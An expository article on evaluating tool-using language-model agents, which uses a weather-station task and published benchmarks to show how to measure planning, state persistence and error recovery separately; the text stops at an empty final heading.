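# Measuring planning, state persistence and error recovery separately in tool-using language-model agents

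## What the three capabilities are and why one success score mixes them

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The agent acts through tools, which are functions that search the web, query a database, run code, edit a file or send a message. People use such agents for programming, data analysis and office work, where one request may take dozens of steps. Evaluators usually give an agent a set of tasks and count how many it completes. The resulting success rate helps people decide whether to rely on the agent, but it is much less useful for finding out why the agent fails. An agent may choose the wrong steps, lose something it had already worked out, or respond badly when a tool breaks. Avoiding these failures takes three capabilities: workflow planning, state persistence and error recovery.

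For example, suppose an office wants to know which of its three weather stations, Harbour, Airport and Hill, was warmest over the past three days. The agent has to fetch the readings from a weather API (an interface that lets one program request data from another), compute a mean for each station, save the table of means to a file, rank the stations from the saved table, and send a report. If the readings are 12, 14 and 16 degrees at Harbour, 15, 17 and 19 at Airport, and 8, 9 and 10 at Hill, the correct report is Airport 17, Harbour 14, Hill 9.

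### The agent loop

The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for developers who build on Claude models. The model produces a structured request, called a tool call, and a surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request.

On the weather task, the harness first assembles the model's context, a text containing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model then generates either a message to the user or a tool call, such as get_readings with the arguments "Airport" and "3 days". The harness parses the call, contacts the weather service and adds the three numbers it receives to the context. It then runs the model again on the longer context, and the model can call get_readings for the next station. This loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. The run's trajectory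 is the ordered record of all messages, calls and results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex resends the whole history with every request, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before. The history keeps growing, but every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can process at once. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. If such a summary leaves out the Airport mean, the model can no longer read that value in the history.

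A tool call produces feedback and a new environment state, and the two are worth distinguishing. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a call as Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*), where tool *d* runs with arguments *u* in environment state *s*, giving feedback *f* and new state *s′*. For the step that saves the table, *f* might be the words "file saved", which enter the context. The new state *s′* is a disk with the table on it, and the table is there whether or not the model looks at it again.

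A run also tests more than the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" to mean only the model and the strategy that turns its outputs into actions, and counts the control loop, the memory layer and any retry logic as harness. If the harness repeats a timed-out request without reporting the timeout to the model, the run doesn't test whether the model can recover from that error.

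### The capabilities on the weather task

Workflow planning means choosing which steps a task needs and in what order, given how they depend on one another. The means depend on the readings, the table on all three means, the ranking on the table, and the report on the ranking. A dependency graph shows each of these dependencies as an arrow. The agent may fetch the stations in any order, but it can't save the finished table before the Airport mean exists. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also counts selecting tools, reasoning about constraints and recognising that a task is infeasible as planning. An agent may choose one step at a time inside the loop without writing down a plan, and then an observer has to infer the plan from the calls.

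Execution means carrying out steps that the agent, or someone else, has already decided on, such as putting the right station name in the call, getting the arithmetic right and writing to the right file. The boundary between planning and execution depends on how coarse the steps are. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) draws it between subgoals, such as filtering a shop's results by price, and the clicks and typing that achieve them. "Compute a mean for each station" is likewise one step in a plan but takes several actions to carry out. An evaluator who divides the task into smaller steps will count some execution errors as planning errors.

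State persistence means keeping an intermediate result available and correct until a later step needs it. The three means are derived variables, which are values the agent computed and will need again. Availability alone is not enough, because a file with today's name may contain yesterday's table. Persistence is also different from a large context window. Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of text a model can attend to, the number of steps a task requires, and whether information remains available later, and they point out that these vary independently. An agent with a short context can finish a long task if its results are saved to disk. If each session starts blank, even a very large context doesn't carry information from one session to the next.

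Error recovery means noticing that a step has failed and getting the run back on track. If the weather service returns a timeout message, the failure is explicit. It is also transient if a second try succeeds. If the service returns Hill's readings under Airport's name, the failure is silent, and the agent has to notice it without an error message. If a failure is permanent, retrying won't help, so the agent must find another way to get the Airport data or tell the office that it has none.

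### Three places where state can live

An agent can keep a value such as the Airport mean of 17 in three places, and the value can be lost in a different way from each. It can be text in the context, as part of a tool result. It can also be a variable in the memory of a running program, such as a Python session that the agent uses for calculations, or it can be stored as a row in a file or a record in a database.

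In *CaveAgent*, Ran, Wan and colleagues (2026) build an agent that can keep intermediate results in a running program instead of the context. They argue that with ordinary tool calls, every intermediate result has to return to the context as text, and the model has to write it out again when a later call needs it. This is tolerable for three means, but it becomes wasteful with a large dataset, and each copy can introduce an error. If a Python session stays open between steps, the model can generate code that refers to a variable by name, without copying its value into the context.

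However, the variable lasts only as long as the program. *Quine* (2026) runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, so state in memory disappears when the process exits, while state in files survives. *Quine* treats the contents of the context window as short-lived state, along with program variables. For evaluation it is better to separate the two, because either can be lost without the other. Compaction can remove the 17 from the context while it is still stored in the Python session, and a restart can clear the session while the 17 remains in the context.

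Files last longer, but only if the agent returns to the same disk. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, each request to the hosted tool starts in a new container, an isolated environment for running programs, unless the developer passes back the identifier of an earlier one. Reusing a container preserves its files, but it preserves Python variables only with newer versions of the tool and a particular way of calling it. The documentation also warns that Claude sometimes acts as if two separate execution environments shared their state. If an agent saves the table in the hosted container and then runs a script on the user's computer to rank the stations, the script will not find the file.

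*Memorix* (2026) notes that ordinary workspace files enter the context only when the agent reads them, so even a file in the right place does not help the model until the agent opens it. More importantly for scoring, the model can rank the stations without opening the file if the means are still in the context, so a correct report is no evidence that the saved table survived.

The places that store an agent's state can also become inconsistent with each other. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update. The reverse can also happen. If someone restores the disk to an earlier point but leaves the conversation history alone, the context still contains "file saved" when there is no file.

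### Four runs with the same wrong report

Suppose the office receives a report that lists Harbour at 14 and Hill at 9 but omits Airport. The agent may have planned badly, with no step for Airport, and so fetched and ranked only two stations. It may have planned correctly but made an execution error, writing only two rows into the save call even though all three means were in its context. A persistence failure could also produce this report if the agent computed all three means, but the harness compacted the context before the save, the summary omitted Airport's 17, and the agent built the table from what remained. Or the agent may have failed at recovery, carrying on without Airport after the request for its data timed out.

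All four runs end with the same saved table, message and score, but they need different fixes. Saving each mean as soon as it was computed would have fixed the run that lost the 17, but it would not have helped the run that never planned to fetch Airport. Sun and colleagues add that a final score also mixes in the effects of the environment. If the weather service is down during one agent's run and up during another's, their scores may differ for a reason unrelated to either agent.

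Successful runs are ambiguous too. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, give the case of an agent that passes an outdated identifier to a later tool and then repairs the damage. The end state is right, and nothing in it shows where the run first went wrong. They call a tool call executable if the tool exists, the arguments fit its declared format, the call's preconditions hold and any earlier values it refers to are present. Let *q* be the share of runs in which every call was executable, *s* the success rate among those runs, and *r* the success rate among the others. Then

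success rate = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

Very different agents can have the same success score. An agent with *q* = 0.7, *s* = 1 and *r* = 0 makes no invalid call in 70% of its runs, succeeds in all of these, and never recovers in the rest. An agent with *q* = 0.4, *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.5 makes an invalid call in 60% of its runs and recovers in half of those. Both score 70%. The better choice depends on how much harm an invalid call does, which may be considerable when calls move money or alter records. The formula still doesn't separate planning from persistence, because the run that never planned to fetch Airport and the run that lost the 17 can both consist entirely of executable calls, in which case both lower *s*.

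### How the capabilities interact

It is hard to tell the three capabilities apart by reading the trajectories, because a weakness in one often looks like a weakness in another. If the agent fetches the Airport readings twice, its plan looks careless, but the second fetch was sensible if compaction had removed the readings after the first. Good planning can also hide weak persistence, because an agent that saves every result immediately seldom has to rely on its context.

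Recovery draws on both planning and state persistence. If the weather service has permanently withdrawn its Airport feed, the agent needs a new plan, perhaps to find an archive, fetch the readings there and convert the units. Aghzal and colleagues describe two ways to replan, in which the agent either continues from the last subgoal it completed or discards the plan and writes a new one. Continuing works only if the Harbour and Hill results still exist, which depends on persistence. Because the response to a permanent failure is itself a plan, it is partly up to the evaluator whether a mistake in it counts against planning or recovery.

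Errors also spread. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) distinguishes a root fault, which is a new mistake by the agent, from a cascade, which results from an earlier fault. A ranking script that crashes because the table has no Airport row is a cascade, though it may be the only visible error in the trajectory. *Aegis* (2025) addresses this by classifying each failed run by its first unsuccessful subtask and ignoring slips that the agent corrects without harm to the outcome. This identifies where to look, but not which capability was at fault. When the Airport request times out and the agent moves on, the first unsuccessful subtask is the fetch, but the agent's mistake was moving on.

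Some runs contain no evidence about a given capability. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), who study agents for computer-security tasks, observe in *Beyond End-to-End Success* that an agent which never discovers a piece of information cannot show whether it would have remembered it. The agent that never obtained the Airport readings had no mean to remember, so it would be a mistake to count its run as a memory failure.

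### From single calls to whole tasks

Early tool-use benchmarks had few of these difficulties because their tasks were simpler. When a score covers only one call, the model has no sequence to plan and no information to carry forward. Xu and colleagues write that research first examined whether a model could pick a suitable tool and write a valid call, and that API-Bank, MetaTool and ToolBench tested how well models recognised what a request required and found the right tool. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that API-Bank had a runnable system of 73 APIs and 314 test cases.

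Later benchmarks scored whole tasks. AppWorld, from 2024, has agents work across nine connected applications and checks the changes they leave in a database, whereas older tests compared the agent's calls with a reference sequence. Checking the end state is fairer because it credits any route that works, but it doesn't show where a failed route broke down. T-Eval instead scored instruction following, planning, reasoning, retrieval, understanding and review separately. The terms also changed. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) uses "tool use" for invoking a single tool and treats choosing a sequence of tools as planning. Xu and colleagues now think it is more informative to ask whether a benchmark isolates a specific failure and can distinguish accidental success from robust work. For the weather task, that means changing the task itself, for instance by giving the agent the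 plan or deliberately breaking the weather API.

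## Turning one task into separate tests

An evaluator can find out which capability limits an agent by running it on several versions of one task. Each version changes a single requirement, for example by giving the agent a correct plan, and keeps the model, harness, tools, weather readings and scoring rule the same. If the agent succeeds more often when it doesn't have to plan, then planning caused some of its failures.

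Every version should use the same tasks, because tasks differ in difficulty and a chance difference between two sets of tasks can look like an effect. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 48 maths problems piece by piece, once with the model's own earlier replies in the context and once without them. Of the 144 pairs of model and problem, the model solved the problem only without the replies in 34 and only with them in 5. Only these 39 pairs help to compare the two versions, because the other 105 had the same result in both.

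Runs on the same task can still diverge after a few steps, leaving one agent in an easier situation than another. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) avoids this by taking 400 prompts from the third turn or later of earlier runs and completing each with five versions of the model's reasoning, so all five versions continue from the same history.

Changing one requirement without changing others is harder. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) built tasks of exactly eight tool operations and varied the longest chain of dependencies among them. A chain of eight requires the same number of operations as eight unrelated ones, but it has one valid order instead of 40,320. Tasks with the same number of operations and the same longest chain can also differ in how many orders are valid. If the longest chain is two, an agent that picks an order at random succeeds one time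 in 16 when the operations form four separate pairs, and one time in 70 when four of them must all come before the other four.

### Four controls on the weather task

In the simplest control, the evaluator gives the agent each of the four subtasks separately, with correct inputs: fetching the readings, computing the means, saving the table, and ranking the stations and sending the report. The averaging subtask therefore starts with all nine readings, even if the agent could not have fetched them. Multiplying the four success rates gives a baseline for the whole task.

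*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind this product rule for the case where every step has the same success rate *p*. If errors are independent, *p* stays constant and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. Its success rate then falls to *s* after about ln *s* / ln *p* steps, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps, and one that gets 98% right has an even chance of finishing about 34. Real agents break these assumptions. Correcting mistakes raises their success rate above *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, while accuracy that falls during a run, as it did in the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, lowers it below *p*<sup>*t*</sup>.

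Models often do worse on a whole task than their results on its parts would suggest. The "compositionality gap" is the share of examples where a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) traces the term to Press and colleagues in 2022. The gap averaged 29% in *AgentCoMa* (2025), which joins a commonsense step to a calculation, and people showed almost no gap on the same questions. Such a gap need not come from a failure of planning or memory. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), models lost accuracy on most datasets when several tasks came in one prompt, although they had solved each task in three out of three separate attempts and seldom ran out of context. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a general explanation. A step inside a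 longer task comes with a context that single-step tests may never have covered, so even perfect accuracy on single steps does not guarantee success on the whole task.

The next control gives the agent the correct plan as an ordered list of steps. The agent still has to carry out the steps and may have choices to make. In *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026), for instance, the agent gets a plan but selects the tool and its arguments at every substep.

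A plan also makes the prompt longer and may encourage the agent to keep going, so the evaluator needs a placebo. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 38 competition maths problems it had previously failed. When given a list of intermediate goals for each problem, the model solved 17 of them at least once in eight attempts. It solved 5 when given goals from a different problem, or general advice to break the problem down.

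In tool-use tests, a placebo can raise scores as much as real help does. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, suggested the correct next tool at each turn of ToolSandbox, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. The score of gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.579 to 0.643, but it reached 0.663 with randomly chosen suggestions and 0.645 with a plain instruction not to give up before trying the tools. The gain from correct suggestions is therefore not evidence of a planning weakness in that model. It may be evidence of one in gemma-4-E4B-it, whose score rose from 0.588 to 0.666 with correct suggestions and fell to 0.553 with random ones.

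To test persistence, the evaluator restates the needed values at each step. Before the agent ranks the stations, the harness adds the means computed by a separate program, "Harbour 14, Airport 17, Hill 9", to the context. It should not remove anything. In a second experiment, Şenol replaced the history of 100-turn dialogues with a correct summary of the current state. Accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.65 to 0.71, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 with the full history. As Şenol points out, the summary also shortened the context and removed the model's earlier replies, so the result supports using a summary but doesn't show why it helped.

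Anand and colleagues keep the history in both versions and repeat the current values in only one. In a small trial with GPT-6 Luna, the success rate was 50 points higher with the values repeated, but 16 runs from two random seeds are far too few to rely on. Repeating the values also adds text. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) controls for added text with a generic prompt of matched length and cost. In that paper, restating the history of each relevant value improved several memory systems by 31.7 to 66.6 points on one benchmark, but the paper attributes only 15.0 to 31.7 of those points to the state structure.

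To test recovery, the harness injects one fault, such as a timeout on the Airport request, and the evaluator compares these runs with otherwise identical runs without the fault. Sun and colleagues break a tool that worked earlier in the run, so the agent's failure is less likely to come from never having known how to use the tool.

Running a second planner through the same faults also helps. *Alpha* (2026) does this for a robot task, comparing a scripted planner with a language model. The script succeeded in 64% of 75 episodes and the model in 44%. The whole difference came from 15 episodes in which the injected fault corrupted the planner's own output, so it isn't evidence of a general weakness in the model. In the other 60 episodes, both planners succeeded on the same 55%. *Alpha* concludes that the model had no reasoning deficit under physical faults, but the same result would appear if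 those faults left nothing for any planner to decide.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs all four controls on many versions of the weather task with different readings. All the numbers here are invented. Alone, the four subtasks succeed at 95%, 90%, 92% and 96%, so independent success would give 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.96, or about 75.5%. The whole workflow gives these results:

| Version of the whole task | Success rate |
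|---|---|
| No help | 50% |
| Correct plan supplied | 62% |
| State restated at each step | 58% |
| Plan supplied and state restated | 74% |
| Plan supplied, state restated, one injected error | 51% |

The unaided agent falls 25.5 points short of the product. With both kinds of help it comes within 1.5 points, so most of the shortfall seems to come from planning and carrying values forward, and little from individual steps becoming harder inside a longer task. This is only an inference, because opposite effects, such as corrected mistakes and a more distracting context, could cancel out.

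The plan adds 12 points by itself and the restated values add 8, but together they add 24. The interaction is

74 − 62 − 58 + 50 = 4 points.

Restating the values adds 8 points for an agent that plans for itself and 12 points for one that has the correct plan. Some runs need both kinds of help, as when the agent never plans to fetch Airport and compaction also removes Hill's mean. Other runs can be rescued by either kind, as when a restated table with an empty Airport row reminds the agent of the step it left out. If help never does harm, the interaction (the 4-point difference between the two gains) equals the share of runs that need both kinds minus the share that either kind would rescue, so at least 4% of runs need both.

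A positive interaction can arise without any special link between planning and memory. Suppose a run succeeds only if planning, persistence and execution all succeed, and each succeeds independently of the others. Execution then succeeds 74% of the time, persistence 62/74 or 84%, and planning 58/74 or 78%. Their product is 48.6%, close to the observed 50%, and this model alone produces an interaction of 2.6 points. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for multiplying abilities in this way. On results from eight kinds of planning question, a statistical model that multiplied two abilities, so that strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other, fitted better than one that added them.

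It is therefore wrong to report that planning "causes" 12 points of failure and memory 8. If the office wants one figure for each, the evaluator can average over the order in which the help is added. The plan is worth 12 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its average is 14. The average for the restated values is 10. These averages are called Shapley values, and they add up to the full 24 points. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same method to divide responsibility among the steps of a failed run, changing a step and rerunning the agent from there. On an artificial case with two interacting steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and the total was 0.909 against a true value of 0.91. The averages hide the interaction, however, and they need many runs. With 200 independent runs per version, the standard error of the 4-point interaction would be about 7 points.

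The injected error lowers success from 74% to 51%. If every run meets the error and the error never helps, about 69% of the runs that would have succeeded still do. The 23-point drop does not apply to the unaided agent, which succeeds less often even without the error. If 69% of its successes also survived, its success rate would fall from 50% to about 34%, a drop of 16 points. The kind of error also matters. A permanent failure requires a new plan, so the drop then reflects planning ability as well as error recovery.

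### What makes a task fit for each test

A planning task must be too hard for an agent that just picks the best-looking action at each step. The weather task doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that takes any step whose inputs are ready will fetch, average, save, rank and report in a valid order without looking ahead. Longer dependency chains don't fix this. Anand and colleagues tested simple programs in place of agents, and those that always took a ready step succeeded almost as often when the longest chain grew from one operation to eight. Over the same range, a program that ignored dependencies went from always succeeding to never succeeding.

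A limited quota would make the weather task a better test of planning. Suppose the agent needs data from six stations and has two requests left for the day. Each request can fetch one of three bundles: one with four stations, or two with three stations each that don't overlap. The bundle of four looks best, but it includes two stations from each bundle of three, so no single request can fetch the remaining two. The agent has to see this before its first request. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of foresight is partly separate from checking the next action. Larger models and longer reasoning improved judgements about which actions were possible now and what those actions would do, but barely improved judgements about what could eventually be reached. The study tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest current models.

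A task that tests state persistence must depend on an earlier result that the agent cannot easily recompute or guess. If the agent loses Airport's mean of 17, it can fetch the three readings again, and the evaluator will see an extra call but no failure. The service could prevent this by releasing each reading only once. Even then, the agent might write one script that fetches, averages, saves and ranks, so that it never has to carry a value from one step to the next. In experiments by Anand and colleagues, a program took a similar shortcut by working out all its later answers from the first observation, so it did not have to keep a record of the changing values.

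An agent can also pass the test by guessing. When Anand and colleagues allowed 56 errors, a program that ignored the stored values and tried the options one by one solved every task, using about 28 calls instead of eight. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) prevent this by counting a step only if the agent's reply contains both the step's own code and a new work-order number from the current request. Repeating an old receipt therefore does not count.

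The task must also need as much state as it appears to. If the office asks only for the warmest station, the agent can remember the name and mean of the warmest one so far and forget the rest. Anand and colleagues deliberately built a task with up to eight stored values that only ever used one, and a program that could hold two values solved it every time. A task can also make the opposite mistake and require information that no agent could have. When the stored values changed at random after each step and the new ones stayed hidden, even a program with perfect tracking never succeeded.

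For a recovery task, the evaluator must know in advance whether the correct response is to retry, to switch to another source or to stop and tell the office. *Bench2Robust* (2026) controls whether each scenario is solvable, so that failure on an impossible task does not count as poor recovery. A recovery test should mix all three cases, because a benchmark with only short timeouts would reward an agent that retries everything, and one with only dead feeds would reward an agent that gives up at once. The test must also reward each response where it is correct. *Bench2Robust* gave no positive reward for correct stopping during training, so it does not show that its agents learned to stop.

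Some recovery tasks also require planning. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) replaces a needed tool with a corrupted one, and the agent has to recognise that the tool is unreliable and then find another path. An agent that notices the problem but can't find another path gets the same failing score as one that never notices, unless the evaluator scores the two stages separately.

Every test also needs tasks of suitable difficulty. Anand and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 256 tasks, and it completed none. Restating the values therefore made no difference to its success rate, so we cannot tell from this result whether the model could retain them. Tasks that are too easy cause the same problem, because a plan cannot raise the success rate of an agent that already succeeds every time.

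### What a control can give away

A control meant to help with one ability may also help with another. If the plan supplied for the weather task includes the line "compute the Airport mean and save it to means.csv", the agent learns which value it will need later and where to keep it, so some of the 12 points in the example may come from help with persistence rather than planning. Restated values can also help with planning, since an agent given a table with an empty Airport row can see what to do next.

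Zhang and colleagues measured how much this can matter in office projects where a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned others that were already finished. With only the conversation history, Qwen3-235B without step-by-step reasoning handled 38% of ten-step projects perfectly. A correct checklist of the project's state raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction at each turn, such as "already done", raised it to 84%. The instruction gives the agent the decision as well as the state behind it, so an evaluator who used it as a state control would credit memory with 46 percentage points instead of 17.

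Restating information can also remove the difficulty under study. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests agents whose users revise a request partway through. Scores fell by 0.103 when nobody repeated the final version of the request, but repeating it masked the drop. Answer formats can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues asked models which actions could ever become possible. The models scored 63% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives about half, and 3% when they had to produce the answer themselves.

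Withholding information to prevent leaks can leave part of a task untested. Wang and colleagues leave the final step out of their plans because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem, and for the same reason they never test that step alone. They report that in 33% to 48% of problems, depending on the model, a model solved every tested step but failed the whole problem even when given the plan and the intermediate answers. About a quarter of these cases were grading errors, and in others the model may have failed on the untested final step rather than on combining the parts.

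On the weather task, the evaluator can measure how much a plan given to the agent also helps with state persistence by writing two versions of it. Both list the same steps in the same order, but only one specifies which values to save. If the agent does better with that version, the improvement comes from help with persistence, and the evaluator should not count it as planning.

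## Scoring a plan before it is carried out

An evaluator can ask the model for a plan and grade it without running it. On the weather task, the model would read the request and the tool descriptions, then write out the calls it intends to make. It has no readings yet, so it has to refer to them indirectly, for example as "the temperatures from the first call". Because nothing runs, lost state and failing tools can't affect the grade. However, it is hard to tell whether an untried plan would have worked.

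### The Agent Planning Benchmark

Sun and colleagues published the Agent Planning Benchmark (APB) in June 2026. It has 4,209 cases in 22 domains, with text, images and video. The tasks come from five existing datasets and from traffic on an online agent platform, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote many of them to make them harder. Tasks take about 12 steps on average.

In 1,109 cases, the model writes a whole plan in one pass, listing every tool call with a description of its arguments and a reason for the call. In another 900, it reads the correct beginning of a trajectory, including the tool results, and predicts the next one, two or three actions without seeing the results in between. The other 2,200 cases add irrelevant tools, break a tool or make the task impossible.

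A model judge, which is a second language model that does the grading, compares each plan with a reference solution. It decides whether the plan is correct, meaning that it is logical, executable and fulfils the whole request. It also gives a grade from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so that a near miss scores higher than a hopeless plan. Finally, it checks for six types of error, several of which can occur in the same plan:

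| Error type | Example on the weather task |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | Forecasting tomorrow's temperatures |
| Incomplete plan or early stop | No step for Airport |
| Broken constraint | Using two days of readings instead of three |
| Faulty logic | Ranking the stations before computing any means |
| Misused tool | Giving get_readings a file name instead of a station |
| Hallucination | Calling a tool that doesn't exist |

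### Whole plans and next steps

All 12 models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, did better at predicting next steps than at writing whole plans. These are the shares of correct answers for four of them:

| Model | Whole plan, all cases | Next 1–3 steps, all cases | Whole plan, same 300 tasks | Next step, same 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 81.0% | 86.3% |
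| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 27.7% | 73.7% |

The last two columns cover the same 300 tasks, so the gap cannot be because the whole-plan tasks were harder. It averaged 33.9 percentage points over all 12 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 23.1 to 44.7. This comparison uses only single-step predictions, the easiest kind, whereas the overall score averages predictions of one, two and three steps. GPT-4o scored 73.7%, 59.0% and 40.0% on these, respectively.

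The judge also grades next-step predictions more strictly than whole plans. For next steps, it must count any potential error as an error and reject vague arguments. For whole plans, it decides whether the plan would solve the task, and the model only has to describe arguments that depend on earlier results. This difference probably helps explain why GPT-5 got 67.3% of its three-step predictions right but scored 74.5% on plans about four times as long. The measured gap between the modes may therefore understate how much harder whole plans are. However, a whole plan has many more places to go wrong, so some gap would appear even if each step were equally easy in both modes.

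When models write a whole plan without feedback, plan length affects some much more than others. GPT-4o's plans were correct in 36.1% of tasks with up to five steps and 3.9% of those with more than 20, while GPT-5's were correct in 77.8% and 75.0%. The two modes rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the choice between them has little effect on a ranking, but it greatly affects conclusions about how well a model plans.

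### Irrelevant tools, broken tools and impossible tasks

To test tool selection, Sun and colleagues added two to ten tools that looked relevant but couldn't help. On average, this lowered GPT-5's whole-plan score from 77.3% to 55.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 79.3% to 67.0%. Next-step prediction scores fell less, from 85.3% to 78.7% for GPT-5 and by about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Part of the fall comes from the grading rule, which required the judge to fail any plan that used one of the added tools, even if the rest of the plan was sound. For example, GPT-5's plan for a study of an invasive fish failed because it included an unnecessary lookup of the species' classification. A weather plan that also looked up each station's altitude would fail too, even though its report would be right. The test therefore measures well whether a model avoids useless calls, which matters when calls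 cost money, but it exaggerates how often extra tools ruin a plan.

The broken-tool setting has 300 cases. In each, a tool returns an error, an equivalent tool with a different name is available, and the model chooses one next action. The judge's instructions count switching to the equivalent or to another suitable tool as correct, which gives GPT-5 a score of 93.6% and GPT-4o 88.6%. The two models differed mainly in which tool they switched to. GPT-5 chose the equivalent in 76.3% of cases and another suitable tool in 17.3%, while GPT-4o did so in 42.3% and 46.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a clearer weakness, calling the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases. That is an error here because the message states that the tool is broken, but it could be the right response to a timeout. Because the test ends after one action, it can't show whether the model would have completed the task.

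In the 400 impossible cases, the correct response is to refuse. GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory constraints and 89% of those with a missing image, but only 40% of those that depended on information it could not get, such as an email address mentioned in a phone call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72%, 53% and 19%, respectively. When Sun and colleagues removed a necessary tool, GPT-5 refused 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. A single refusal score would hide these differences between kinds of impossibility.

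### Whether better plans led to better runs

Sun and colleagues also had three models carry out their plans on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 from τ²-bench, a benchmark of conversational agents. Each model ran the tasks without a plan, with its own first plan, and with a revision it made after Gemini 3 Pro criticized that plan. ToolSandbox scores are the percentage similarity between the agent's trajectory and the required one, and τ²-bench scores are average rewards.

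| Benchmark and model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan | Plans judged correct, first → revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5% → 84.5% |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5% → 88.0% |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5% → 92.0% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0% → 65.5% |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5% → 62.5% |
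| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0% → 83.5% |

Revised plans gave better results than first plans in all six comparisons, so the judge's criticisms identified defects that mattered in execution. But the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, saw the reference solution or the success criteria before it criticised a plan. Its instructions forbade it to reveal any steps or arguments, yet the planner could still learn what it had missed from a comment such as "the plan leaves out a station". There was also no placebo, such as a critique of another task's plan, so some of the gain could come from asking the planner to think again.

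Plan scores were also only loosely related to results. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly doubled its share of correct plans on τ²-bench, but its reward rose by only 0.07. GPT-4o earned a reward of 0.56, although the judge rated only 35% of its first plans correct. If every τ²-bench task earns either 0 or 1, GPT-4o succeeded on at least 21% of tasks with a first plan that the judge had rejected. By the same reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed at least 14% of tasks despite a correct revised plan. These mismatches are possible because an agent can repair a bad plan while carrying it out, and can also execute a good plan badly or depart from it.

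### Matching a plan to a reference graph

If there is a reference plan, an ordinary program can grade the model's plan against it. WorFBench, a 2025 benchmark by Qiao and colleagues, does this with two scores. One treats both plans as sequences and finds the longest correct subsequence, which is the largest set of steps that appear in the same relative order in both. The other treats them as dependency graphs and finds the largest common subgraph, which is the largest set of steps with exactly the same dependencies among them in both. *ComfyUI-R1* (2025) uses the same method to test a model that generates workflows.

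In either case, precision *P* is the number of matched steps divided by the number of steps in the model's plan, and recall *R* is the number of matched steps divided by the number of steps in the reference. The final score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

Suppose the reference plan for the weather task has five steps: get the Harbour mean, get the Airport mean, get the Hill mean, save the table, and report the ranking. Arrows run from each mean to the table and from the table to the report.

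Plan A leaves out Airport but otherwise matches the reference. Four steps match, so precision is 4/4, recall is 4/5, and F1 is 0.89 for both the sequence and the graph. Plan B has all five steps in the right order, so its sequence score is 1. But it ranks the stations directly from the means instead of from the saved table, so every arrow into the report in its graph differs from the reference. The largest common subgraph therefore contains only the other four steps, and the graph F1 is 4/5, or 0.80.

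The graph score is therefore higher for Plan A, which produces a report without Airport, than for Plan B, which produces a correct one. Plan B may deserve some penalty if the office wants the ranking to come from the saved file. But F1 treats all steps as equally important, so a plan that misses one can get a nearly perfect score and still be useless. This is why *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of agent workflows, recommends scoring a workflow's structure separately from the results of running it.

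### When several plans are valid

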